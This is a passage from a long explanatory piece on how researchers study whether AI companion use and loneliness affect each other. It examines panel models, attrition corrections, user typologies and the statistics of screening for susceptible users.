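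School surveys reach many of these children but miss those who are absent, and lonely or distressed students may be absent more often. Researchers could also invite teenagers from the same randomly chosen households as the adults and ask them the same questions, so they could compare the two groups directly. Pew's survey leaves out people in institutions. If Edith moved into a nursing home, she would no longer be eligible, even though she might then have more reason to talk to a chatbot.

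## Which comes first, loneliness or use

If Edith moved into a nursing home and an interviewer found her lonely and fond of her chatbot, the interviewer could not tell from her answers which came first. The move may have made her lonely, so she talked to the chatbot more. Or long evenings with the chatbot may have kept her out of the common room, where she might have made friends. Or her hearing may have got worse, making typing easier than talking and leaving her lonelier even if the chatbot had no effect on her. Interviewing ten thousand more residents on the same day would not help, because lonelier residents would use chatbots more under all three explanations.

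On the compensation view, people are lonely before they start using chatbots, while on the exposure view loneliness may develop afterwards. Both could be right if lonely people turn to chatbots and then become lonelier. Asking users how lonely they used to be would rely on their memory.

### Following the same people

A better approach is to survey the same people more than once. Psychologists usually analyse such surveys with a cross-lagged panel model. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, cites a review of 270 articles in which more than 90% of the models for two-way relationships were of this kind. The model has two equations:

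loneliness at survey 2 = a + b × loneliness at survey 1 + c × use at survey 1 + error

use at survey 2 = d + e × use at survey 1 + f × loneliness at survey 1 + error

With L for loneliness and U for use, these become L₂ = a + bL₁ + cU₁ + error and U₂ = d + eU₁ + fL₁ + error. The numbers b and e measure how much loneliness and use persist between surveys, while c measures how well use predicts later loneliness, and f how well loneliness predicts later use. Suppose researchers measure loneliness on a ten-point scale and use in hours a week, and c is 0.2. Of two people who were equally lonely at the first survey, the one who used a chatbot for an hour more each week would then be 0.2 points lonelier at the second, on average. If f is also above zero, lonelier people go on to use chatbots more, and loneliness and use could each increase the other.

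Even when chatbots have no effect on anyone, c can be above zero. Two people may be equally lonely at the first survey because one is always that lonely and the other is having a bad month. By the second survey, the person who had the bad month has probably recovered. If people who are always lonely tend to use chatbots more, the heavier user will usually be the one who is still lonely, and c will include this difference as if it were an effect of chatbot use.

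Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, used simulations to show that stable differences between people can produce spurious results. They proposed a version that splits each score into three parts:

loneliness = group average at that survey + the person's usual distance from the average + a temporary departure

In symbols, L₂ = M₂ + P + L′₂. P has no number because it is the same at every survey. Statisticians call it a random intercept, which gives the new model its name. Use splits in the same way, and the two original equations then apply only to the temporary departures:

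L′₂ = bL′₁ + cU′₁ + error

U′₂ = eU′₁ + fL′₁ + error

Now c shows whether people become lonelier than they usually are after using a chatbot more than they usually do. The result can differ completely from that of a comparison between people. In Usami's example, a hard workout can trigger a heart attack, even though people who exercise regularly have fewer heart attacks.

Two invented people, Nadia and Paul, show how this might happen with chatbots.

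| | Survey 1 | Survey 2 | Survey 3 | Survey 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia's loneliness (0 to 10) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Nadia's hours a week with a chatbot | 7 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Paul's loneliness (0 to 10) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Paul's hours a week with a chatbot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Nadia is lonelier than Paul in every survey and always uses a chatbot more, so anyone comparing the two would link chatbot use with loneliness. But whenever either of them uses a chatbot for an hour more than usual, their loneliness at the next survey is one point below their own average, and after an hour less than usual it is one point above. Within each person, c is therefore −1. The ordinary cross-lagged model, which also compares Nadia with Paul, gives −0.1, which makes the chatbot seem to do almost nothing to reduce loneliness.

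The newer model also has limits. It needs at least three surveys, as *Re-examining the pain–depression vicious cycle in knee osteoarthritis* explains, because two can't separate a person's usual level from a temporary departure. It also can't rule out other temporary causes. Someone who loses a job may use a chatbot more this month and feel lonelier next month, even if the chatbot plays no part. And if years with a companion have raised a person's usual level of loneliness, the model will count the rise as a stable trait.

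Statisticians still disagree about which model to use. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* responds to researchers who defend that older model. But Sorjonen, Melin and colleagues (2025), in *Using triangulation to evaluate findings from random-intercept cross-lagged panel models*, reanalysed data from 400 people in which the newer, random-intercept model had suggested that curiosity and creativity reinforce each other, and their other models contradicted that conclusion. A result from any single model is therefore provisional.

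### A year of surveys in four countries

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults every four months for a year. According to PsyPost, 2,149 people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia completed at least one of the four surveys, and 979 completed them all. At each survey, between 26% and 30% had recently used a chatbot socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as looking for company.

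Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, with a single question about feeling emotionally isolated and with a broader measure of social connection.

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more use later? | Did use predict more loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No significant effect |

Loneliness predicted greater use on both measures, which supports the compensation view of who turns to chatbots. The evidence that use leads to loneliness comes from the single question. In Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which chatbots are unlikely to reshape. She expects any changes to be "relatively subtle".

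That is plausible, but the single question is also less precise. Folk and Dunn would have to test the difference between the two effects to show that use affects isolation more than connection.

Their data on major life events fit poorly with the compensation view. People tended to feel less socially connected four months after a breakup, but they did not use chatbots more. If people turn to chatbots to replace missing company, they should do so after a breakup. However, few people in any survey will have had a breakup in the previous four months, so a modest increase would be easy to miss. Some may also have turned to a chatbot for two weeks and stopped long before the next survey.

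Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. They looked for patterns instead of testing one prediction with a method fixed in advance. With so many possible choices of measure and adjustment, some results will be significant by chance, so a registered report would be a better test.

Chatbot use could make people lonelier over several months even if, as experiments found, a short conversation makes them less lonely. Talking to a chatbot might relieve someone's loneliness tonight but replace the phone call that would have kept a friendship going. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving but shouldn't replace better food. In the trial that compared a chatbot with a randomly chosen student, talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than keeping a journal did.

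### Character.AI users a year later

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users between September 2024 and September 2025, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Users who scored one standard deviation higher on intensity at the start scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on companionship use a year later, after adjustment for their initial companionship use and how much they disclosed to chatbots.

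The exposure view predicts this result, but the intensity scale measures more than use. Respondents also report how many chatbots they feel able to talk to about private matters, and whether they would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available. A user who was already attached would therefore score as an intense user, and might well still want companionship a year later.

The researchers also gave a companionship score of zero to the 108 people who had stopped using the app. Since intense users were more likely to stay, this coding by itself creates a link between early intensity and later companionship. Without those 108 people, the coefficient is 0.28, so most of the association remains. But when the researchers identified companionship from users' own descriptions of their chatbots, excluding the 108 people lowered the coefficient from 0.20 to 0.10, and the interval then included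 zero (−0.03 to 0.24).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that sustained use is associated with lower well-being. But intensity of use at the start had no significant direct association with well-being a year later (−0.03, interval −0.13 to 0.06). The significant association (−0.08) was between intensity and well-being in the same follow-up survey, after adjusting for where people had started. The app could have made people unhappy, but an unhappy year could just as easily have led them to use it more. The researchers also left earlier well-being out of their equations for later use, so they did not test whether lower well-being leads to more use.

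The researchers propose that the association arises because AI companions displace human company. At the follow-up, more intense users spent less time with other people in person (−0.17), and those who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two gives a tiny indirect effect of about −0.02.

The larger problem is that Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only at the follow-up, with one question about the past week. Without an earlier figure, they can't tell whether contact fell, as displacement would require. A man who stopped seeing his friends because he preferred his AI companion would give the same answer as a man whose friends had moved away before he downloaded the app.

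The first wave also seems to have largely the same sample as Zhang and colleagues' earlier survey of 1,131 users. They recruited both samples through the survey site Prolific, with the same entry requirements and $4 payment, and the recruitment periods overlapped. In the earlier sample, 59.5% had a partner and 49.9% had used the app for over a year, compared with 59.4% and 49.5% in the later one. These differences are about what one would expect if the researchers had added 51 people to the original group. Agreement between the earlier survey and this first wave is therefore not independent confirmation.

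### People who did not come back

The follow-up lost 743 of its 1,182 participants, an attrition rate of 62.9%. Most of them, about 704, had become inactive on Prolific, so Zhang and colleagues could not contact them. Of the remaining 478 or so participants, about 92% returned.

People can leave a survey site for reasons that matter to the study, such as a new job or a new relationship. Those who returned tended to have had lower well-being and lower intensity at the start. Single people were also more likely to return, and the share of participants with a partner fell from 59.4% in the first survey to 48.1% at the follow-up. A reader who saw only those percentages might think many users had broken up.

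Average loneliness is just as easy to misread, because the two surveys cover different groups. The average was 4.19 in the first survey and 3.94 in the second, on a seven-point item where higher scores mean less loneliness. The first average includes everyone, while the second includes only the 439 people who returned, who were lonelier to begin with. To find out whether users became lonelier, researchers should compare those 439 people's answers in the two surveys.

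Attrition can also distort the relationship between use and loneliness. Suppose that over a year, 50 of 100 heavy users become lonelier, compared with 30 of 100 light users. If 40% of the people in each group return for the follow-up, whether or not they became lonelier, the researchers will find the correct rates, 50% and 30%. But if only 20% of the heavy users who became lonelier return, and 40% of everyone else, the researchers will see 10 lonelier people among 30 heavy users (33%) and 12 among 40 light users (30%), so the gap between the groups will shrink from 20 percentage points to about 3.

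### The Heckman correction

Zhang and colleagues corrected for attrition with a Heckman selection model, which they had also used for the donated chats. They applied the model in two steps for their analysis of well-being.

They first used people's answers at the start to predict who would return. This gives each person a score, z, and the predicted chance of returning is Φ(z), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. They then calculated a quantity called the inverse Mills ratio:

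λ = φ(z) ÷ Φ(z)

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The ratio is high for people who returned against the odds. It is about 0.3 for someone with an 84% chance of returning, 0.8 for someone with a 50% chance, and 1.5 for someone with a 16% chance. In the second step, the researchers added λ to their equations:

well-being at follow-up = other predictors + k × λ + error

Someone who returns despite a 16% chance probably has a reason that the first survey did not record. Perhaps they have just lost their job and have time to fill in questionnaires. If such reasons also affect well-being, people with a high λ will be happier or unhappier than the other predictors suggest, and k will reflect the difference.

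The method assumes that the unmeasured influences on returning and on well-being follow a joint bell-shaped distribution. It also works much better with a variable that affects whether people return but has no direct connection to well-being. Without such a variable, λ adds little information to the other predictors, and the correction depends heavily on the exact shape of the assumed distribution.

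Zhang and colleagues' Heckman model included the number of tasks people had already completed successfully on Prolific, which was the strongest predictor of returning. This is a sensible choice, but people who do many online surveys may also spend less time with other people. In the analysis of intensity, the coefficient for λ in the equation for in-person contact was 0.18, so people who returned despite a low predicted chance of doing so spent more time with others. Under the Heckman model, this reflects selective return. But the same result could appear because frequent survey-takers go out less, in which case the correction would introduce an error. Zhang and colleagues accept that the method can't remove every bias from unmeasured differences.

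### A year before and a year after Replika

Old social media posts can show what people were like before they mentioned a companion. For *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, a team led by Aalto University in Finland found 3,451 Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika". The team treated each person's first post or comment in a Replika forum as the starting date, and collected everything that person wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

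The researchers compared these people with users of forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, forums about voice assistants, and general forums about films and cute animals. They estimated from earlier posts how likely each person was to belong to the Replika group, then compared people with similar estimates. This left 1,984 Replika users. They calculated the effect as a difference in differences:

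effect = (after − before for Replika users) − (after − before for the comparison group)

This removes stable differences between the groups, much as the random intercept removes stable differences between people. It assumes that the groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had used Replika.

The researchers then used language classifiers to estimate how many posts expressed loneliness or suicidal thoughts. The share of lonely posts among Replika users rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points relative to the three comparison groups, and the share of suicidal posts rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points. The researchers also report that lonely language was 63% to 106% more common among Replika users than in the matched groups. These percentages sound much larger than the percentage-point increases because lonely posts are a small share of what most people write.

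Most of the difference in loneliness seems to come from changes in the comparison groups. The reported change was close to zero for Replika users (0.03) and between −0.30 and −0.47 for the other groups. Matching might explain this. To find film fans who wrote like future Replika users, the researchers may have had to pick fans who were having an unusually lonely year. Those fans would tend to become less lonely the next year anyway, which would make the Replika users look worse by comparison. Matching is a weaker explanation for the result on suicidal language, which rose among the Replika users themselves (0.12).

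A person's first post in a Replika forum is also an unreliable starting date, because it may come long after their first conversation with the chatbot. Some people may have posted only because something had gone wrong, such as the removal of erotic role-play. In addition, only the year after the starting date includes posts from Replika forums, where people discuss loneliness and relationships. Repeating the analysis without those posts could show whether they affect the results.

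The researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, many of whom had first turned to one during a period of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. A bereavement could lead someone both to start using Replika and to write sad posts for a year. Matching people on their posts from the previous year would miss a death that happened the week before they started. But one participant described something closer to displacement, saying that they no longer saw the need for a circle of friends because Replika was enough.

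Aalto University's press release *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* calls the study "one of the first causal, long-term examinations" of the subject, but the researchers say in the paper that an observational study like theirs cannot establish true causality.

### Starting before the first conversation

Everyone in the Character.AI study had used the app for more than a month before the first survey, and about half had used it for more than a year. Their loneliness at that point could already have resulted from using it. To find out whether loneliness came first, researchers need to measure it before people start using the app.

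The most reliable way to find out which comes first is to recruit people who have never used an AI companion and measure their loneliness regularly, before and after some of them start. This is expensive because most of them won't start during the study. If 5% of non-users took up a companion each year, researchers would have to follow 6,000 people for a year to observe about 300 new users. The other 5,700 would still be useful because they would show how loneliness changes in people who don't start.

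A cheaper option is to recruit people on the day they sign up for an app. But people may sign up on an unusually bad day. Suppose someone's loneliness is normally 4 out of 10 but reaches 8 on the evening they download the app. It will probably be back near 4 a month later whether or not the app helped. Researchers would need a comparison group, such as people who signed up at the same time but had to wait a month for access.

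The time between surveys should match how quickly loneliness and use affect each other. If people open an app within an hour of feeling lonely and feel better by bedtime, surveys four months apart will miss the sequence. Short questions several times a day could capture it, especially alongside logs of when each conversation began. Researchers could then see whether a person feels lonelier than usual in the hour before talking to their companion, and how they feel afterwards. But someone who has to report their loneliness five times a day may start to notice it more. Researchers would also have to continue for months, with occasional longer surveys, to learn whether this pattern leads to attachment.

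Random assignment gives the clearest evidence on whether use changes loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant average effect from three weeks with Replika, and Fang and colleagues found none from the voices and conversation types they assigned. But randomly assigning people to use a chatbot can't show whether loneliness makes people seek one out. To test that, researchers would have to change how lonely people are, for example by offering a weekly lunch club to a randomly chosen half of a group of lonely companion users. If the people offered the club became less lonely and their bonds with their companions then weakened, compared with the other half, that would be strong evidence for the compensation view.

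Updates and outages offer another test, because an individual user's loneliness can't affect when they happen. Researchers could compare changes in loneliness among users of the affected app and users of a rival, but only if they were already surveying both groups. Even then, they would learn only how losing a companion affects people who already have one, not whether those people would have been less lonely if they had never downloaded the app.

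## Can studies identify susceptible users

Experiments that give people an AI companion or take one away estimate its average effect. A parent or doctor usually wants to know about one person, for example whether that person would have been better off without the app. People often confuse three kinds of finding that might seem to answer that question.

A risk factor is a characteristic that is more common among attached people than among others. A moderator is a characteristic that changes the effect of using a companion, so that the same use has a larger effect on people who have it. A predictor distinguishes individuals accurately enough that most of the people it flags become attached and most of the others do not.

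In the hypothetical population of 10,000, loneliness is a risk factor for attachment but not a moderator, because it affects only who starts using a companion. A taste for role-play is a moderator. If everybody started using a companion and responded as current users do, half of the 2,000 people who enjoy role-play and a tenth of the other 8,000 would become attached, or 1,800 people in all. But it is a mediocre predictor, since half of the people who enjoy role-play would not become attached.

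### Comparing use with non-use

Calling someone susceptible is a claim about what using a companion would do to them. For attachment the comparison with non-use is easy, because nobody is attached to a companion they have never used. For harms such as loneliness it is much harder, because people become lonelier for many reasons. Suppose researchers knew these invented figures:

| | Become lonelier in a year with a companion | Become lonelier in a year without one |
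|---|---|---|
| People who live alone | 30% | 30% |
| People who live with others | 15% | 5% |

Suppose an AI companion makes some people who live with others lonelier but has no effect on people who live alone. If a survey finds that users who live alone are still twice as likely to become lonelier, a newspaper might call them the vulnerable group. Even researchers who knew the companion affected only people who live with others couldn't tell which of them it had harmed. Of every 15 in that group who became lonelier, five would have done so anyway, and nobody can observe the same person's year both with and without a companion.

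In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for 14 days in a randomly chosen group and for one day in the rest. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, whose members also saw people in person more often.

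The researchers then examined two possible moderators. Daily time spent on ChatGPT made no difference to the effect, but account age did. The estimated fall in loneliness was about twice the average for people whose accounts were one standard deviation older than average, and about zero for those whose accounts were one standard deviation newer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long use may have made AI a bigger part of people's routines, but early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

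This experiment is poorly suited to identifying the most susceptible users because it accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Tomas would probably have refused. Dropout was also uneven, with 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group leaving before the final survey.

### Sorting users into types

Another approach is to divide users into types and look for a type that is doing badly. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. They used k-means clustering to group people with similar answers about use, loneliness, problematic use and other psychological and social characteristics. Researchers must choose the number of groups for this method, and Liu and her colleagues chose seven, partly because seven were easy to interpret.

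| Profile | Share of users | Loneliness | Chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23.0% | Low | Average |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18.3% | Below average | High |
| Lonely light users | 14.6% | High | Average |
| Lonely moderate users | 13.6% | High | Average |
| AI-wary light users | 11.9% | Low | Average to low |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 10.9% | High | Average frequency, short sessions |
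| Disengaged light users | 7.7% | Average | Minimal |

Fulfilled dependent users and lonely moderate users both scored high on problematic use, but only the second group was lonely. Liu and colleagues conclude that similar use can lead to very different outcomes. The survey can't establish this, because the groups were defined partly by loneliness and were therefore bound to differ in it. The lonely moderate users may also have been just as lonely before they started using a companion app.

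The groups are not well separated either. A silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, compares how close people are to their own group and to the nearest other group. The average was −0.04, so the typical person fitted a neighbouring group about as well as their own. Liu and colleagues call the profiles exploratory, and tested them only on the 404 people used to form them. They still describe the three lonely groups, 39% of the sample, as particularly vulnerable, and recommend tools to identify users at risk.

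A statistical model from the same survey accounts for about half of the variation in loneliness (49.6%). Its strongest predictors were neuroticism (0.36) and having a small social network (−0.32 for network size). These would also predict loneliness in people who have never used a chatbot, so the model may be a poor basis for such a tool. Chatbot session length had no significant direct association with loneliness (0.06), but the model also adjusted for problematic use. If long sessions lead to problematic use and that makes people lonely, this adjustment would hide part of the harm.

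In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) grouped 467 American and British adults who talked to AI socially. They used latent profile analysis, which assumes that a sample is a mixture of hidden groups and estimates each person's probability of belonging to each one. They based the groups on five measures: practical motives, how enriching the exchanges felt, how in tune with the AI people felt, how much they thought it could feel, and how much they saw it as part of themselves.

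The researchers chose five profiles because a sixth mostly split existing groups, although six fitted the data better on one standard criterion. The profiles range roughly from people who score low on everything to people who score high on everything. A single score for closeness might therefore describe users nearly as well, without a cut-off that puts two similar people in different types.

The profiles accounted for only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The most closely bonded group, 6.5% of the sample or about 30 people, was the least lonely, averaging 2.63 out of 7. The least bonded group averaged 4.05. Looking for susceptible users among lonely people first would therefore have missed many of those with the closest bonds, though nobody knows whether they were less lonely to begin with.

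Sahandi and Banks took their data from an earlier study by Banks, which had two samples. They used only the larger one, so they did not test whether the five profiles would appear again in the second sample of 249 people. Their profiles also do not replicate the seven from Liu and colleagues, because the two teams grouped people by different characteristics. Sahandi and Banks list eight earlier typologies of people's relationships with machines, each with two to seven groups. To show that a typology describes more than one sample, researchers would have to use the same measures each time, find the same groups in new people, and check that people stay in their group when surveyed again.

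Bond strength and vulnerability are easier to study when researchers group users by each one separately. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) groups users once by the strength of their bond with a companion and again by psychological risk, a combination of depression, anxiety and loneliness. Researchers can then test whether people at high risk form stronger bonds, which they couldn't do if a single profile combined bond and risk.

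*The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) arranges possible influences in six layers: the relationship between user and chatbot, the immediate setting, links between settings such as home and work, company decisions, culture, and time. The paper is conceptual, with no sample, and it does not sort people into groups. If a user is distressed when a chatbot is unavailable, a researcher using the framework would ask which layers are responsible. The cause could be an anxious temperament, or an update the user doesn't know about.

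This is a useful objection to the idea of a susceptible type, since the same person could be at risk with one product and not with another. It also complicates experiments, because two people who start with identical chatbots will have different ones after hundreds of conversations if the chatbots adapt to them. But the framework includes so many influences that almost any result would fit it, and Fabes and colleagues say it does not determine whether an attachment is good or bad for someone.

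### Why moderators are hard to establish

Suppose a trial gives an AI companion to a randomly chosen half of its participants. To test whether loneliness is a moderator, researchers could estimate the effect separately in the lonelier and less lonely halves of the sample, then subtract one estimate from the other. Each estimate uses half as many people as the estimate of the average effect, which doubles its variance (the square of its standard error). Subtracting adds the two variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the average effect. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting a difference half that large takes 16 times as many.

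The experiment by Zhao and colleagues supplies realistic numbers. If their test was two-sided, its p-value of 0.028 implies a standard error of about 0.045 for the average effect, so a comparison between halves would have a standard error of about 0.09. Suppose that giving up AI reduces loneliness by 0.15 standard deviations in the lonelier half and 0.05 in the other half. The average is still 0.10, but the effect is three times as large in lonelier people. An experiment of the same size would have only about a 20% chance of detecting that difference. For an 80% chance, it would need:

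n = 625 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.09 ÷ 0.10]² ≈ 4,000 people

Using each person's exact loneliness score instead of splitting the sample in half would reduce this to about 2,500, if scores follow a bell curve and the effect rises steadily with loneliness.

A small study that finds a moderator will probably overestimate its effect. With 625 people, the estimated difference between the halves would have to be at least 0.18 to reach significance, nearly twice the true difference of 0.10, so every significant result in the right direction would be an overestimate.

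Studies can also produce findings by chance. If researchers test 20 unrelated characteristics and none of them matters, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Liu and colleagues found one moderator in an exploratory analysis, with a p-value of 0.049. Longer sessions were associated with slightly more loneliness among people strongly drawn to the company of someone close to them, but not among people less drawn to it. It would be a mistake to warn the first group about long sessions unless the result is replicated.

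### Screening 10,000 people

A screening test's sensitivity is the share of attached people it flags, and its specificity is the share of unattached people it does not flag. In the hypothetical population, 240 of the 10,000 people are attached. The table compares flagging everyone who is lonely with using an invented test that has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | People flagged | Attached people found | Share of flagged people who are attached | Attached people missed |
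|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness alone | 2,000 | 72 | 3.6% | 168 |
| Invented test | 1,168 | 192 | 16% | 48 |

The invented test finds 80% of the 240 attached people, but it also flags 10% of the other 9,760, which is 976 people. Most of the people it flags are not attached, simply because so few people are. In general:

share of flagged people who are attached = sp ÷ [sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)]

With 2.4% of the population attached, a test with 80% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 98% for half of the people it flags to be attached.

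The same test would work much better if researchers gave it only to the 800 users. It would flag 248 of them, and 77% of those would be attached. Picking lonely users would work less well than picking users at random, because 18% of lonely users are attached, compared with 30% of all users.

But testing users finds people who are already attached. A test of susceptibility should identify people before they start using a companion, and 1,560 people in this population have never used one but would become attached if they did. Harm is even harder to predict because it is rarer. If a fifth of attached people were harmed, that would be 48 people in this population. A test for harm with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag more than 1,000 people, and fewer than 4% of them would be harmed.

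### The cost of each mistake

The invented test wrongly flags about five people for each attached person it finds. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the app does with the people it flags. If it shows them a page of advice, reaching one person who needs it justifies showing it to five who don't. If it locks their accounts, five people lose something they enjoy, and the attached person may grieve the loss of their companion.

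False alarms can also carry a stigma. If a health worker told Edith that she was at risk of becoming attached to a machine, she might be embarrassed enough to give up ten pleasant minutes a day and get nothing in return. Fabes and colleagues warn that practitioners who work in an alarmist climate may treat a normal response to a chatbot as a disorder. The opposite mistake is to reassure someone who needs help, such as Tomas, whom any test based on isolation would miss.

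Companies could try to reduce both errors by analysing conversations continuously instead of using a questionnaire, but this would intrude on what people tell a companion in confidence. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready* (2026) that privacy law focuses on data collection, while chatbots make "inference protection" necessary. For example, a company might infer that a user is lonely because they write at three every morning, even if they never mention it.

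An accurate score could also help a company exploit the people it identifies. Uğuz (2026) argues in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?* that companies dependent on engagement may turn emotional vulnerability into a profitable category. A company that knew which users would find it hardest to leave could use that knowledge to refer them to a counsellor or to send them more notifications.

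Screening has fewer of these drawbacks when researchers use it only to recruit participants. Fang has suggested screening for severe loneliness before a follow-up to the trial with OpenAI, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*. A study that included many severely lonely people would estimate the effect on them more precisely. It would also need people who aren't lonely to show whether the effect on them differs.

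### Does harm fall on people with the least support?

Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argued in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026 that AI companions could deepen social inequality. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes their paper as a framework built on existing evidence, not a new trial. In their account, people with strong relationships use a companion to supplement them, for instance to rehearse a difficult conversation, while people without such relationships use it as a substitute. The second group then gets less practice with other people and may lose social skills, which the team calls "social deskilling". That could make human company harder and the companion more attractive.

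In 2002, the social psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues reported that internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less, a pattern they called the "rich get richer" model. The case for a similar pattern with AI companions may be stronger, according to SmarterArticles, because a lonely person in a 1990s chat room was at least talking to other people.

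According to this argument, social support is a moderator, meaning that the same product helps people who have support and harms people who don't. Kraut also worked on the most direct test so far, a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues. They found no evidence that companionship use changed the relationship between network size and well-being. People with small networks were more likely to use Character.AI for companionship and to have low well-being, but there was no sign that companionship use was worse for them than for others.

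Public accounts of this research make a stronger claim. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) presents it as evidence of harm to people with limited networks, and Stanford's news summary says that such people felt lonelier "after" seeking emotional support from chatbots. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether they became lonelier afterwards. In an earlier abstract, Zhang and colleagues also linked companionship use to especially low well-being in people who lacked strong human support. The current abstract makes that claim only about intensive use and self-disclosure.

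The null result doesn't refute the argument. Only about 133 of the 1,131 users named companionship as their main use, so a comparison of those with larger and smaller networks could easily miss a real difference. Other evidence is also inconclusive. Attachment style seems to moderate the link between loneliness and intimacy with a companion, but this doesn't show who is likely to be harmed. In their later study, Zhang and colleagues say it is still unknown what determines whether a companion supplements a person's relationships or accompanies a retreat from them, and they list loneliness, offline support and attachment style among the possible factors.

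Harm could also be unequal without any moderation. In the hypothetical population, lonely people are four times as likely as others to use a companion. If using one harmed every user slightly and equally, lonely people would suffer four times as much harm per head. The same loss might also matter more to them, since someone with one remaining friend has more to lose by neglecting a friendship than someone with ten. This version of the argument requires only that isolated people use companions more, which has much better support, and that companions do some harm on average, which remains uncertain.

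If companions harm only people without support, screening for those people makes sense. If companions harm everyone equally, a safer product protects everyone and does the most for isolated people, because more of them use it. Most of the measures Zhang Qiyang and colleagues recommend, such as limits on manipulative features and compulsory procedures for users in crisis, don't require identifying susceptible users in advance.

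### Validating a screening tool

To validate a screening tool, researchers would first have to fix its questions and cut-off, then give it to people who had never used an AI companion and follow those who started. A tool nearly always looks more accurate in the sample used to build it, because it partly fits chance patterns in that sample. Researchers should report how many people in the new sample became attached but were missed by the tool, and how many were flagged but did not become attached. They should also check the tool's calibration. For example, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% chance of becoming attached should become attached.

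To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points, researchers would need about 250 people who became attached. If 30% of new users became attached, as in the hypothetical population, that would require about 820 new users. Researchers would need many more to check that the tool worked equally well for teenagers and pensioners, or on Replika and ChatGPT. They would also have to repeat the check as products changed, because a major update could change who becomes attached.

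All this would show that the tool predicts attachment. To show that it predicts harm caused by a companion, researchers would have to randomly assign people with high and low scores to start using one now or wait. If people with high scores became lonelier by the same amount whether they started or waited, their scores would have predicted loneliness that the companion didn't cause. The tool would identify susceptible users only if starting to use a companion increased loneliness more among people with high scores than among people with low scores.

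Even an accurate tool might not help, because a warning could embarrass people or make them hide their use. The last step would be a trial in which researchers randomly assigned schools or clinics to use the tool or not, then compared loneliness and well-being among everyone in both groups, including people the tool had wrongly flagged.
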